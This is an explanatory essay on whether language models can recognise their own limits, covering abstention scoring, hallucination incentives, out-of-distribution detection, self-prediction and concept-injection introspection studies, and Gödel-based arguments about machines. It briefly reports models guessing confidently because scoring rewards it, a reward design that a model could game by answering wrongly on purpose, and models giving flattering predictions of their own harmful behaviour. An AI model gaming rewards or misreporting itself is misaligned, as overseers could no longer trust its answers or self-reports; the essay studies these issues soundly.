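Claude flagged 32 of its 68 errors, while Gemini flagged only 8 of its 73. Gemini still looks better by the kind of score AwarenessBench uses, because its replies matched its performance on 907 questions and Claude's on 818. But Gemini would have matched on 927 if it had said Yes every time.

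Which model is more useful depends on how heavily errors are penalised. Suppose each model answers only the questions to which it says Yes. With *L* = 3, Gemini scores about 700 points and Claude about 680, because Claude skips so many questions it would have answered correctly. With *L* = 9, Claude scores about 460 and Gemini about 320.

Both models have a modest ability to tell what they know, which is evidence against a complete form of the blindness claim. Park and colleagues also tested whether training could improve this ability in five small open models. Their method makes many copies of a model, each with slight random changes to its parameters. Every copy answers the trivia questions and the questions about what it knows. The method then shifts the original model's parameters towards those of the copies with the highest rewards, and repeats the process.

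For each question, a model that says Yes earns 2 points if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that says No earns 1 point either way. If the researchers had rewarded only saying Yes after right answers and No after wrong ones, a model could have earned full marks by deliberately answering every question wrongly and saying No.

*d*′ ranged from 0.04 to 0.64 before training and from 0.89 to 1.02 afterwards. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 had the largest final value. When that model said Yes, it was wrong 54 per cent of the time before training and 30 per cent of the time afterwards. This is a large improvement, but its Yes would still often mislead someone who relied on it.

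A model might achieve such gains by learning which topics look easy, without using any information about its own knowledge. To test this, Park and colleagues taught a model invented facts before the training, then checked whether it could tell which of them it had learned. It became better at this too, although the training had not included questions about whether it knew those facts. The improvement also carried over to other datasets and to languages other than English. Even before training, the models' Yes and No probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones slightly better than chance, so the training strengthened an existing signal. The next section covers whether such a signal amounts to introspection.

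### Why models guess

Models often state falsehoods confidently, which is odd if they have usable signals of what they do not know. Kalai and colleagues explain these errors, known as hallucinations, in two stages.

The first stage is pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, argues that a model that predicts text well should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. The 2025 paper derives this from a simpler task, which is to sort valid statements from errors. Any language model can do this task by accepting every statement whose probability is above a certain level. Let *V* be the set of valid statements and *E* the set of plausible errors. If a model makes mistakes at a rate err(sort) on an equal mixture of valid statements and errors, then the rate at which it generates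 errors satisfies:

err(generate) ≥ 2 × err(sort) − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model's text probabilities are, and is usually small after pretraining. Birthdays that never appear in the training data follow no pattern, so the model can only sort them at random, with an error rate of about a half. Each person has one correct birthday and 364 incorrect ones, so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 1/364. When such a model gives a birthday missing from its training data, it will almost always be wrong.

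The number of facts that appear exactly once in the data gives an estimate of how many others are missing. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthday facts wrong after pretraining.

Despite this result, the model may still have a signal of its uncertainty. For an unknown birthday, a well-calibrated model would give each date a probability of about 1/365, which accurately represents its ignorance. The error occurs when the program that generates text picks one of those dates and prints it. A model that always replied "I don't know" would avoid the error, but it would be useless for predicting text.

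Later training could teach the model to abstain in such cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else, which is the abstention rule with *L* = 0. Suppose model A answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly and abstains on the rest. Model B gives the same 60 correct answers but guesses on the other 40 and gets 4 of them right. Under the usual scoring, B outscores A by 64 to 60, despite making 36 errors. With *L* = 3, A still scores 60 and B scores 64 − 108 = −44.

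They conclude that adding a few hallucination tests will not help much while most influential benchmarks reward guessing, so the scoring of those benchmarks has to change. The abstention results give this some support. Kirichenko and colleagues compared versions of one model, Tülu 3, from successive stages of training and found that abstention fell after the stage that rewarded only verifiably correct answers. They suspect that the clear-cut reward caused the drop, but did not test a version of that stage that penalised errors.

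Public benchmarks are only partly to blame, though. A company that trains a model chooses its own rewards and could penalise errors however the benchmarks are scored, at the risk of a lower place on the leaderboards. The argument also implies that a model's apparent blindness to its limits is partly a matter of policy, since the model may be able to tell which of its answers are guesses, as a student who guesses on every exam question may.

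### Inputs unlike the training data

All these signals are less reliable when an input differs from the data that shaped them. Suppose a classifier distinguishes two kinds of object by a single measurement *x*, and its confidence that an object is of the first kind is:

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*x*/2))

In training, *x* ranged from −4 to 4. At *x* = 4 the classifier's confidence is 88 per cent, which may be well calibrated. At *x* = 40 it is above 99.9999 per cent, although the training data included nothing like that object. The formula gives higher confidence the farther an object is from the boundary between the two kinds. Many neural networks behave like a linear formula far from their training data, so they can be overconfident in the same way.

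Designers can add a separate detector for unfamiliar inputs. For the network with ten switches, which trained on 1,000 of the 1,024 possible settings, the detector can simply store those 1,000 and flag the other 24. This method is useless for photographs, because almost every new photograph differs from all the stored ones and would be flagged. A detector for photographs has to ignore differences that don't matter, and the training data may not show which those are. In CoinRun, every new level had a new layout, which the agent handled well, and the change that mattered was the coin's position.

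There is also a mathematical limit. Let *P* now be the distribution of familiar inputs and *Q* that of unfamiliar ones, and let *R* be the set of inputs that a detector flags. The detector catches a share *Q*(*R*) of unfamiliar inputs and raises false alarms on a share *P*(*R*) of familiar ones. For any choice of *R*:

*Q*(*R*) − *P*(*R*) ≤ TV(*P*, *Q*)

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any one set. It is 1 if *P* and *Q* never overlap and 0 if they are identical. If it is 0.3 and the designers accept false alarms on 5 per cent of familiar inputs, no detector can catch more than 35 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, however much computing power it has.

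Designers also rarely know *Q* in advance. A detector that raises few false alarms must leave most familiar-looking inputs unflagged, and a new source of data might produce only familiar-looking inputs. Zhen Fang and others proved in 2022 that when familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap, no method can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar data. They also found conditions under which learning is possible, such as when the set of inputs is finite, the two kinds of data don't overlap, and the detector is flexible enough to draw any boundary, as with the ten switches.

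This problem is particularly difficult for language models when the correct answer to a question changes after their training ends. One dataset in AbstentionBench includes such questions. Their wording can be the same as before the change, so the total variation distance is 0 for a detector that reads only the question. Models that were more accurate overall tended to abstain less on these questions.

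A model can still deal with this if it has information from outside the question. If it knows today's date and roughly when its training data end, it can infer that its answer about who holds an office may be out of date, and search before replying. Similarly, McCarthy's robot with the broken sensor cannot count on noticing a low battery, but it knows this about itself and can check the charge another way.

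## Whether models know their own abilities and states

A system that can tell when one answer is a guess may still be unable to tell what it is generally bad at. That requires some model of itself. With such a model, it might predict which kinds of task it will fail before trying them, or predict its own behaviour better than an outside observer with the same evidence. It might also introspect, which means reporting an internal state in a way that depends on that state rather than on general knowledge about such systems. A system could have any of these abilities without the others, so they need separate tests.

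### Predicting which kinds of task will go wrong

Kim and Moon (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested 27 open and 6 commercial models that take both images and text as input. They sorted 12,855 questions from existing benchmarks into 13 kinds, such as counting, reading text and visual mathematics. Before a model answered any questions, they described one kind in a prompt, gave two examples and asked what percentage of 100 new questions like these the model would get right. They scored the predictions only for the 11 kinds whose questions ranked the models reliably.

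Of the 26 open models that kept to the answer format, 23 overestimated their scores. On average, the 26 predicted 84 per cent and achieved 72. Some of the strongest commercial models underestimated theirs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 predicted 18 percentage points less than it achieved, and Gemini 3.8 Flash 12 points less. GPT-6.1 Terra predicted an average of 86 per cent and achieved 87. But it predicted its lowest score for finding details in high-resolution images, where it answered 94 per cent of the questions correctly.

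Kim and Moon then took pairs of kinds and checked whether each model had predicted the lower score for the one it was worse at. The open models had done so in 52 per cent of pairs, barely better than chance. When asked directly which of two kinds they would do better on, models chose correctly only 42 per cent of the time. Using the average accuracy of the other open models to predict which kind a model would find harder gave the right answer in 94 per cent of pairs.

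That last figure also shows why a correct prediction is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Visual mathematics is hard for nearly every model, so a model that has learned this from its training data can correctly predict that it will do badly. A person who has never used the model could make the same prediction. To test what a model knows about itself specifically, researchers have to control for the difficulty that all models share.

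Kim and Moon do this with two straight-line fits. For each kind of task *k*, let *a*ₖ be the model's accuracy, *p*ₖ its prediction and *o*ₖ the average accuracy of the other models:

*a*ₖ = α + β*o*ₖ + *e*ₖ

*p*ₖ = γ + δ*o*ₖ + *u*ₖ

The remainder *e*ₖ is positive where the model does better than expected from the other models' results, and the remainder *u*ₖ is positive where it predicts it will. The score is the correlation between the two. A model whose predictions reflect only what is hard for every model, or only its own overall level, scores 0.

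The open models averaged 0.12, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.28. When Kim and Moon replaced each model's predictions with those that other models had made about themselves, the average was −0.01. The difference just missed statistical significance, so the models may have a little knowledge of their particular weaknesses, but not much.

Experience helped the models predict their overall accuracy. A record of 15 past answers on the same kind of task, marked right or wrong, cut the average error in their predictions from 22 to 12 points. The same answers without the marks cut it only to 19. The researchers also trained three models to predict their own accuracy. On new kinds of task, their average predictions came within about 2 points of their actual accuracy, but the models still could not reliably tell which kinds were harder for them. When trained on another model's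 results, they learned to predict that model's overall accuracy instead.

The missing information became available once the models started answering questions. Kim and Moon had each model answer five questions of each kind, without marking the answers, and averaged the probability it gave to them. This average scored 0.26 on the same measure, and its score was above zero for 23 of the 26 open models. With every question included, it scored 0.78 for GPT-6 Luna, whose stated predictions had scored −0.03. But when the open models were asked right after each answer how likely it was to be correct, their replies scored only 0.13.

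A scaffold could use this signal even though the model's statements hardly reflect it. The scaffold could give the model a few trial questions of each kind, read the probabilities and pass the kinds the model seems weakest at to another system. Whether we then call the system unaware of its weaknesses depends on whether we count the scaffold as part of it.

### Agents that estimate their chance of success

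Before starting a long task, an agent has to decide whether to attempt it, and it has no answer to check yet. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan (2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, although most could rank tasks by their chance of success better than random guessing. Newer and larger models were generally no better at ranking, except among Claude models. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through tasks with many steps.

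The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so their poor decisions came mostly from errors in those estimates. Some models, but not all, lowered their estimates and made much better decisions after seeing their own failures.

More recent agents have the same problem. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks from the description alone. On one benchmark, the average estimate exceeded the true success rate by 13 points for GLM-5.2 and by 38 points for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. On a harder benchmark, the gaps were 15 and 41 points. The models gave lower estimates for the harder tasks, but these reflected only part of the extra difficulty.

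Models remain overconfident even after finishing a task. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), a Gemini model reviewed completed work and estimated a 77 per cent chance of success when the true rate was 22 per cent. If an error loses 3 points, as in the earlier abstention example, an agent that always gave 77 per cent would clear the 75 per cent threshold, submit everything and lose about 2.1 points per task. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

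### Predicting oneself better than an observer can

A model might predict its own behaviour well because it has learned how AI systems usually behave. In 2024, Felix Binder and others designed a test of whether a model also has privileged access, meaning information about itself that an observer lacks. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model to predict the first one's behaviour, using the same records for both. If the first model predicts itself better than the second does, it presumably has privileged access.

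*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model predicted itself more accurately. This is good evidence that a model can draw on something beyond its record, though it may simply work out what it would answer and report that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, also supports this, noting that when researchers train a language model to interpret another model's internal activity, starting from the model under study usually works better than starting from a different one.

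Later tests have often failed to find such an advantage. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two models with 8 billion parameters to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study that compared 21 models' judgements about language with the probabilities they gave to sentences. The match seemed to come from similarities between the models rather than from each model's access to its own probabilities.

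Apparent introspection can also come from visible clues. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a model that wrote a sentence and then correctly reported its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each token. Another model could infer the temperature just as well from the same text. The first model's answer depended on the style of the sentence, and an unusually wild style can mislead it as easily as any other reader.

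The broadest test is by Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, who used nine evaluations of behaviour, such as lying under pressure and giving in to users. In one of these, a model answers a question correctly, the user objects, and the researchers record how often the model abandons its answer in each school or university subject. Asked to predict this, Llama-3.3-70B gave 0 per cent for every subject. Across all the evaluations and 12 model configurations, predictions correlated with actual behaviour as follows:

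| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model on "capable AI agents in general", with the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, with the exact test questions | 0.35 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

In some of the evaluations, the models behaved too similarly for self-knowledge to make any difference. They differed a great deal in two evaluations where agents had to follow a policy, but self-predictions there correlated with behaviour at only 0.11 and 0.22, while other models' predictions about themselves scored 0.24 and 0.21. The largest models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, had no detectable advantage in predicting themselves.

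Asking about "you" instead of AI agents in general consistently made the predictions more flattering. Predicted rates of harmful behaviour fell by about 15 percentage points. Training a model on its own record improved some predictions but also changed its behaviour, so the predictions partly reflected how it behaved before the training.

### Inferring self-knowledge from choices

Since what models write about themselves is biased in this way, it may be better to watch what they do. Animals can't describe what they know, so researchers often let them skip trials and check whether they skip the ones they would get wrong. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts this idea into two games for language models.

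In the Delegate Game, a model sees how well a teammate did on earlier questions. It then tries to maximise the team's score by answering each new question itself or passing it to the teammate. A model that can use its own confidence should pass the teammate the questions it is likely to miss. Ackerman knew which questions these were because each model had already answered all of them in a separate test.

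A model could also delegate questions that merely look hard, so Ackerman controlled for features such as topic, length and how difficult people found them. After these controls, the correlation between getting a question right earlier and choosing to answer it was weak, at no more than about 0.3 for any model or question set.

This may understate what the models can do, because a model can be confident and wrong. Ackerman therefore also used the entropy of a model's earlier answers. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to option *i*, the entropy is:

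*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one option and highest when it gives every option the same probability. The correlation between low entropy and choosing to answer reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. More recent models generally did better on both measures.

The models rarely benefited from it. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what the better player would have scored alone, by 5.4 points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. Some models barely delegated, even to a teammate with a perfect record. As with abstention, a system may have a usable signal of its limits and still fail to act on it.

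The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate the answer it would give. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. It learns, truthfully or not, that the answer was wrong and that it must choose a different one. To be sure of changing its answer, it has to work out what it would have said. Models also change answers for no good reason, so in a comparison condition Ackerman told them only that their response had been lost. If *c* is the share of answers that change in each condition, the score is:

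(*c*ᵥᵣₒₙ₉ − *c*ₗₒₛₜ)/(1 − *c*ₗₒₛₜ)

A model that changes 20 per cent of "lost" answers and 60 per cent of "wrong" ones scores 0.5, about the best any model achieved. Guessing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise could also raise the score. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini had results on both sets of multiple-choice questions that Ackerman could not explain in one of these ways.

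Ackerman calls these abilities "limited", meaning that they are coarse, appear in only some contexts, and seem to differ from their human counterparts. A person who knows what she would answer can avoid giving that answer, and should find this easiest when she is sure of it, but the models were more likely to change an answer when they had been unsure of it.

### Reporting an injected concept

Neither game shows which internal state a choice depended on. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed the internal state of several Claude models directly and checked whether their reports changed with it. The main experiment works like this:

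1. *Find a pattern for a concept.* Lindsey asks the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and records its activations, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next. Subtracting the average for many other words leaves a list of numbers, *v*, that represents bread.
2. *Explain the experiment.* A prompt tells the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
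3. *Inject the concept.* Starting just before the question, Lindsey adds the pattern to the activations *h* at one layer. With *s* for the strength of the injection, the new activations are *h*′ = *h* + *sv*.
4. *Ask.* The prompt asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.
5. *Judge the reply.* It counts as a success only if it is coherent, claims a detection, names the right concept and claims the detection before mentioning the concept.

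The last condition matters because injecting "bread" makes the model more likely to write "bread", and it could then infer the injection from how odd the word looks in its output. To answer yes before writing the word, it needs some internal signal that its state is unusual.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials when the injection used the best layer and strength. On 100 trials without an injection, the standard Claude models never claimed to detect one. Even a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent would probably have produced at least one false alarm in 100 trials. The injections did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions whose right answer was no, so they did not simply bias it towards saying yes.

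The ability was fragile. The model didn't notice injections that were too weak, and produced garbled text when they were very strong. In one failed trial with the concept "ocean", it denied detecting anything and then added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injection.

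In a related experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, and the model afterwards described the word as an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that word, the model tended to describe the word as intended. It apparently used its earlier activations to judge whether the word was intended. This is evidence for introspection, but it also shows that introspection can produce a false report, because the model had never intended to write the word.

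### Replications and rival explanations

Other researchers have repeated the experiment on models whose internal workings anyone can inspect. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used 821 concepts. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts in an earlier exchange and removed them before asking, so the model had to use traces left in its memory of the conversation. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined which parts of the network were responsible.

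| Study | Model | Detected | Also named correctly | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 3.6–53.9%, depending on layer | 1.3–13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 4.3–31.7%, depending on layer | 0.7–12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.3%, or 39.9% with a helpful document | Tested separately | 0.2%, or 0.8% with the document |
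| *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* | Gemma 3 27B | 10.8%, or 63.8% with refusals disabled | 4.6%, or 24.1% | 0%, or 7.3% |

The helpful document explained how a model might access its earlier states, but it lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75 to 38 per cent. The Gemma result suggests that training a model to refuse requests also makes it deny having internal states it could report. Both findings make it hard to measure how much a model can detect, because a small change in the prompt or training can hide the ability.

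*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced the detection of injections to features that respond to many different injections and suppress other features that otherwise make the model answer no. Similarly, a familiar name suppresses Claude 3.5 Haiku's tendency to decline a question. Models that had only learned to predict text lacked the mechanism and reported an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one.

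The models were much worse at identifying the injected concept. About 75 per cent of Qwen3-235B's wrong answers were "apple". If it could read the concept directly, its wrong answers should have been related to the right one. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is odd and then guesses what. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that their model could often pick the right concept from a list of nine, but injecting a concept also makes the model more likely to choose it, whether or not the model has recognised it.

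Some of the detections may also reflect a general tendency to answer yes. Under one setting, Qwen3-235B claimed in 29 per cent of its coherent replies to feel as though it had hands, and it agreed 16 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the same setting, it claimed to detect its own injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so the tendency does not explain all of those detections, but it might at many other layers.

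Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, make the most important criticism. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials that left the model's activations alone but used a strange prompt telling it that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought on these trials too. When asked to choose between a manipulated prompt, an injected thought and neither, the models could not reliably tell them apart.

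They also argue that real introspection requires a representation of an internal state, not merely an effect of one. A few lines of code could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded some size. The message would usually be right and would depend on the internal state, but nobody would say the program had examined its own thoughts.

A model can learn to report an internal signal accurately without using that signal. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found that ordinary training on examples taught a model to do this. Changing the signal during training, so that only reports that followed the change were correct, reduced the problem.

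### How much this counts against blindness

Singh and colleagues' criticism matters more for introspection than for the blindness claim. A system that detects an anomaly has recognised that something is wrong, even if it can't tell whether the cause is a strange prompt or altered activations. But misdiagnosing the cause could lead it to the wrong remedy, such as ignoring a sound prompt.

A more serious difficulty is that, although the injection experiments undermine the common claim that a machine's statements about itself can never depend on its internal state, detecting an injected thought about bread doesn't show that a model can find out what it is bad at. Ackerman's games come closer to testing this ability, because the models had to act on how likely they were to be right. Many did so slightly better than surface clues alone would allow. This refutes the claim that no such system can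 recognise its limits, but the ability is too weak to rely on.

It is unclear how much newer models have improved. The newest model Lindsey tested was Claude Opus 4.1, and the newest Ackerman tested were from August 2025, so their figures may be out of date. But most of the six commercial models Kim and Moon tested are from 2026, and only one, Claude Haiku 5.5, picked the harder of two kinds of visual task more reliably than a prediction based on the open models' average accuracy.

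However, a system can discover a limit without looking inward. Many people learn that they are colour-blind only when they fail a test, because nothing in their experience reveals what they are missing. The models that received a marked record of their answers learned something about their limits in a similar way.

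## Limits that cannot be proved from the inside

A marked record of past answers can reveal a weakness in a system, but only a proof can guarantee that its reasoning will never lead to a contradiction. In the 1930s, Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing found that a system that works by fixed rules cannot produce some proofs and predictions of this kind. Lucas based his version of the claim on Gödel's results, and he thought that conscious beings are not subject to the limits they describe.

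### The halting problem

Suppose the sorting program from the first section has written a routine and is about to test it. Some routines contain a loop that never ends, so the program could use a checker that reads a routine and reports whether it will ever stop. Turing's 1936 work implies that no checker can do this correctly for every program.

To see why, imagine that someone has written such a checker, `halts(p, x)`. It always gives an answer, which is "yes" if program *p* eventually stops when it runs on input *x* and "no" if it runs forever. A program is also a piece of text, so we can run it on its own text. We can then write this short program:

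```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) is "yes":
        loop forever
    else:
        stop
```

Given any program, `contrary` uses the checker to predict whether that program will stop when run on its own text, then does the opposite. When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop forever. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker can exist.

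Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because of the table below, in which each row shows what one program does with each text.

| | Text of A | Text of B | Text of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | **stops** | runs on | stops |
| B | stops | **stops** | runs on |
| C | runs on | stops | **runs on** |
| `contrary` | runs on | runs on | stops |

The last row reverses the entries on the diagonal, so it differs from every other row in at least one place, however many programs the table lists.

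The proof rules out only a checker that always returns an answer and is always right. A checker that may return "don't know" can still be very useful. For example, it might confirm that every loop in a sorting routine counts down from the length of the list, so the routine must stop.

The result also assumes unlimited memory. A closed program on a machine with *n* bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, so if it is still running after 2ⁿ steps, it has repeated a state and will never stop. But a checker that counts those steps needs memory for the count as well as for the program, so it won't fit inside the machine it checks.

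### Gödel's theorems

A formal system has axioms, which are the statements it starts from, and rules for deriving other statements from them. A mechanical procedure can check whether a text is a proof in the system. The system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless, because it proves every statement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the two theorems roughly as follows, for any consistent formal system *F* that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic:

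- First theorem: there are statements in the language of *F* that *F* can neither prove nor disprove.
- Second theorem: *F* cannot prove that *F* is consistent.

Some theories that do not meet the conditions are complete, which means that they prove or disprove every statement in their language. Examples are the theory of adding whole numbers, without multiplication, and the standard formal theory of Euclidean geometry.

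A version of the first theorem follows from the halting problem. Suppose *F* proves only truths and, for every program, proves either that it stops or that it never does. A checker could then settle any case by going through the proofs in *F* until it found the relevant one. But no checker can settle every case, so some program must run forever without *F* being able to prove that it does.

Gödel's own proof produces a particular sentence. He gave every statement and every proof a number, so that arithmetic could describe proofs. He then constructed a sentence *G* for which *F* proves:

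*G* ↔ ¬Prov(⌜*G*⌝)

Here ⌜*G*⌝ is the number of *G*, and Prov(*n*) means that *F* has a proof of the statement with number *n*. So *G* is true exactly when *F* cannot prove it. If *F* proved *G*, that proof could be checked within *F*, so *F* would also prove Prov(⌜*G*⌝), which contradicts *G*. A consistent *F* therefore cannot prove *G*, so *G* is true.

This reasoning is simple enough for *F* to carry out. Writing Con(*F*) for the statement that *F* is consistent, *F* proves:

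Con(*F*) → *G*

If *F* also proved Con(*F*), it would have a proof of *G*, which a consistent *F* cannot have. That gives the second theorem.

A statement that one system cannot prove may be easy to prove in another. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent, using a form of induction that goes beyond those axioms.

### Lucas's argument

Turing had already considered an argument from these theorems in his 1950 paper, where he called it the mathematical objection. He accepted that for any machine there are questions it will answer wrongly or not at all. But he pointed out that nobody had proved that the human intellect is free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers too. In the passage that Lucas quotes, he added that someone who catches out a machine has scored a "petty triumph" over only that machine, not over all machines at once.

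Lucas replied that the question is whether any single machine could do everything a mind can. His argument has these steps:

1. A machine is a formal system in physical form. Whatever it can produce as true corresponds to a theorem of some system *F*.
2. A machine that models a mind must be consistent and able to do arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's first theorem, there is a sentence *G* that this machine cannot produce as true.
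4. A person who follows Gödel's argument can see that *G* is true.
5. The person can do something the machine cannot, so her mind is not that machine.
6. The same reasoning works against any machine that anyone specifies, so no mind is a machine.

Lucas accepted that a machine might outdo people at almost everything, because a single difference between minds and machines is enough for his conclusion.

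Lucas then connected the mathematics to consciousness. Asking a machine about its Gödel sentence means asking about its own processes, which he described as asking it "to be self-conscious". On his account, a conscious being that knows something also knows that it knows it, and so on for as long as anyone asks. It does this as a single being, without a second self watching the first, so he concluded that only a machine needs an extra part to consider its own performance. He admitted that at this point his thesis was becoming a matter of "conceptual analysis" more than mathematical discovery.

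Gödel's proof counts against this contrast. The formula Prov belongs to the language of *F*, and *F* uses it to prove things about its own proofs without any new part. It fails only at proving its own consistency. The theorems also do not depend on consciousness, so they would apply to a conscious being too if a program could list everything that being could prove. Lucas therefore needs another reason to think people are different, and only step 4 could provide it.

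### Whether people can see that the sentence is true

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made the strongest objection to step 4. Gödel's argument shows only that *G* is true if *F* is consistent, so a person who wants to assert *G* must first know that *F* is consistent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is wide consensus that arguments like Lucas's fail, and Putnam's objection is the standard reason.

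The machine can prove the same conditional. *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (Benacerraf, 2003; first published in 1967) describes an imaginary machine called Maud that works through Gödel's argument about itself and derives "if Maud is consistent, then *G*". In 1986, Natarajan Shankar used an automated prover to verify a proof of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, and in 2013 Lawrence Paulson verified both theorems with the proof assistant Isabelle. People planned those proofs and guided the software, so the work shows that machines can check Gödel's reasoning step by step, but not that they could have discovered the proofs.

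People can tell that some simple systems are consistent, but experts have been wrong about complicated ones. In 1932 the logician Alonzo Church suggested to Gödel that the incompleteness theorems might not apply to a system Church had devised. Stephen Kleene and J. Barkley Rosser later proved that Church's system was inconsistent. A system that captured everything a human mind can do would presumably be far harder to assess.

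In *Satan stultified*, his 1968 reply to Benacerraf, Lucas (2003) argues that anyone who claims a machine *T* is equivalent to him must concede that *T* is consistent, because no inconsistent machine could be. In his view, this concession supplies the missing knowledge and lets him assert *T*'s Gödel sentence, which *T* cannot do.

Putnam thought that this kind of reasoning confuses two claims:

- I can see that, if *T* is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true.
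- If *T* is consistent, I can see that its Gödel sentence is true.

The second does not follow from the first. I can see that, if a jar contains an even number of coins, two people can share them equally. It doesn't follow that, if the number is even, I can see that they can share them equally, because I may not have counted the coins. Lucas answered that he may assume *T*'s consistency for the sake of argument. He may, but his conclusion still depends on that assumption, and *T* can reach the same conclusion from it. If an opponent's concession that *T* is consistent lets Lucas drop the "if", *T* can drop it too when given the same concession as an axiom. Lucas would call *T* with the new axiom a different machine, but he has also added to his own beliefs.

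Lucas also argued that people can reasonably believe in their own consistency. Their contradictions are mistakes, which they correct when they notice them. If they were inconsistent machines, they would be willing to assert anything. He called this belief in their consistency "an act of faith" and accepted that it cannot be formally proved.

This attitude is sensible, but a machine could have a similar policy. It could look for contradictions, correct those it finds and treat a long record without serious ones as evidence that its methods are sound. Lucas objected that everything a machine does follows its program, so even its informal conclusions are theorems of some formal system. But that system would include the machine's guesses and errors as well as its proofs, so it might well be inconsistent, and Gödel's theorems do not restrict inconsistent systems. Turing had said in a 1947 lecture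 that such theorems do not limit the intelligence of a machine that is not claimed to be infallible.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* summarises his 1994 version. Suppose a formal system *F* captures all my reasoning. I know my reasoning is sound, so *F* is sound. Adding the assumption that I am *F* gives a system *F*′, which is therefore also sound, so I can see that the Gödel sentence of *F*′ is true. But on that assumption my reasoning is that of *F*′, which cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose concluded that no formal system captures my reasoning.

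This version relies even more heavily on self-knowledge. The philosopher David Chalmers thought its weakest point was the premise that we know we are sound, and argued that this premise alone leads to a contradiction. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, gave the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which mathematicians accepted for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error. Penrose replied that only "unassailable" truths count, not every belief mathematicians hold. McDermott found this too vague, since nobody has a test for identifying unassailable truths.

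Penrose also concluded that consciousness must depend on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. Chalmers replied that it is no easier to see why quantum processes should produce experience than why computation should.

### Whether people know which machine they are

Benacerraf thought that Lucas's argument did establish something, though much less than Lucas claimed. He assumed that everything I can prove is true, and showed that no program *W* can meet all of these conditions:

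- I can prove that *W* includes basic arithmetic.
- I can prove that everything *W* proves is something I can prove.
- *W* can prove everything that I can prove.

If all three held, I could prove that *W* is consistent, because *W* proves only what I can prove. *W* could then prove this too, so by Gödel's second theorem *W* would be inconsistent. Lucas concludes that the third condition must fail for every program. Benacerraf points out that one of the others might fail instead. I may be a machine whose program is so complicated that I cannot work it out, or cannot prove these things about it. If so, he writes, my nature prevents me from obeying the injunction "know thyself".

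One of Lucas's two replies to Benacerraf was that this leaves the view that people are machines with no content, since "you are some machine or other" predicts nothing. That would be a fair objection to a psychological theory, but Benacerraf only has to show that the view is consistent with Gödel's theorems.

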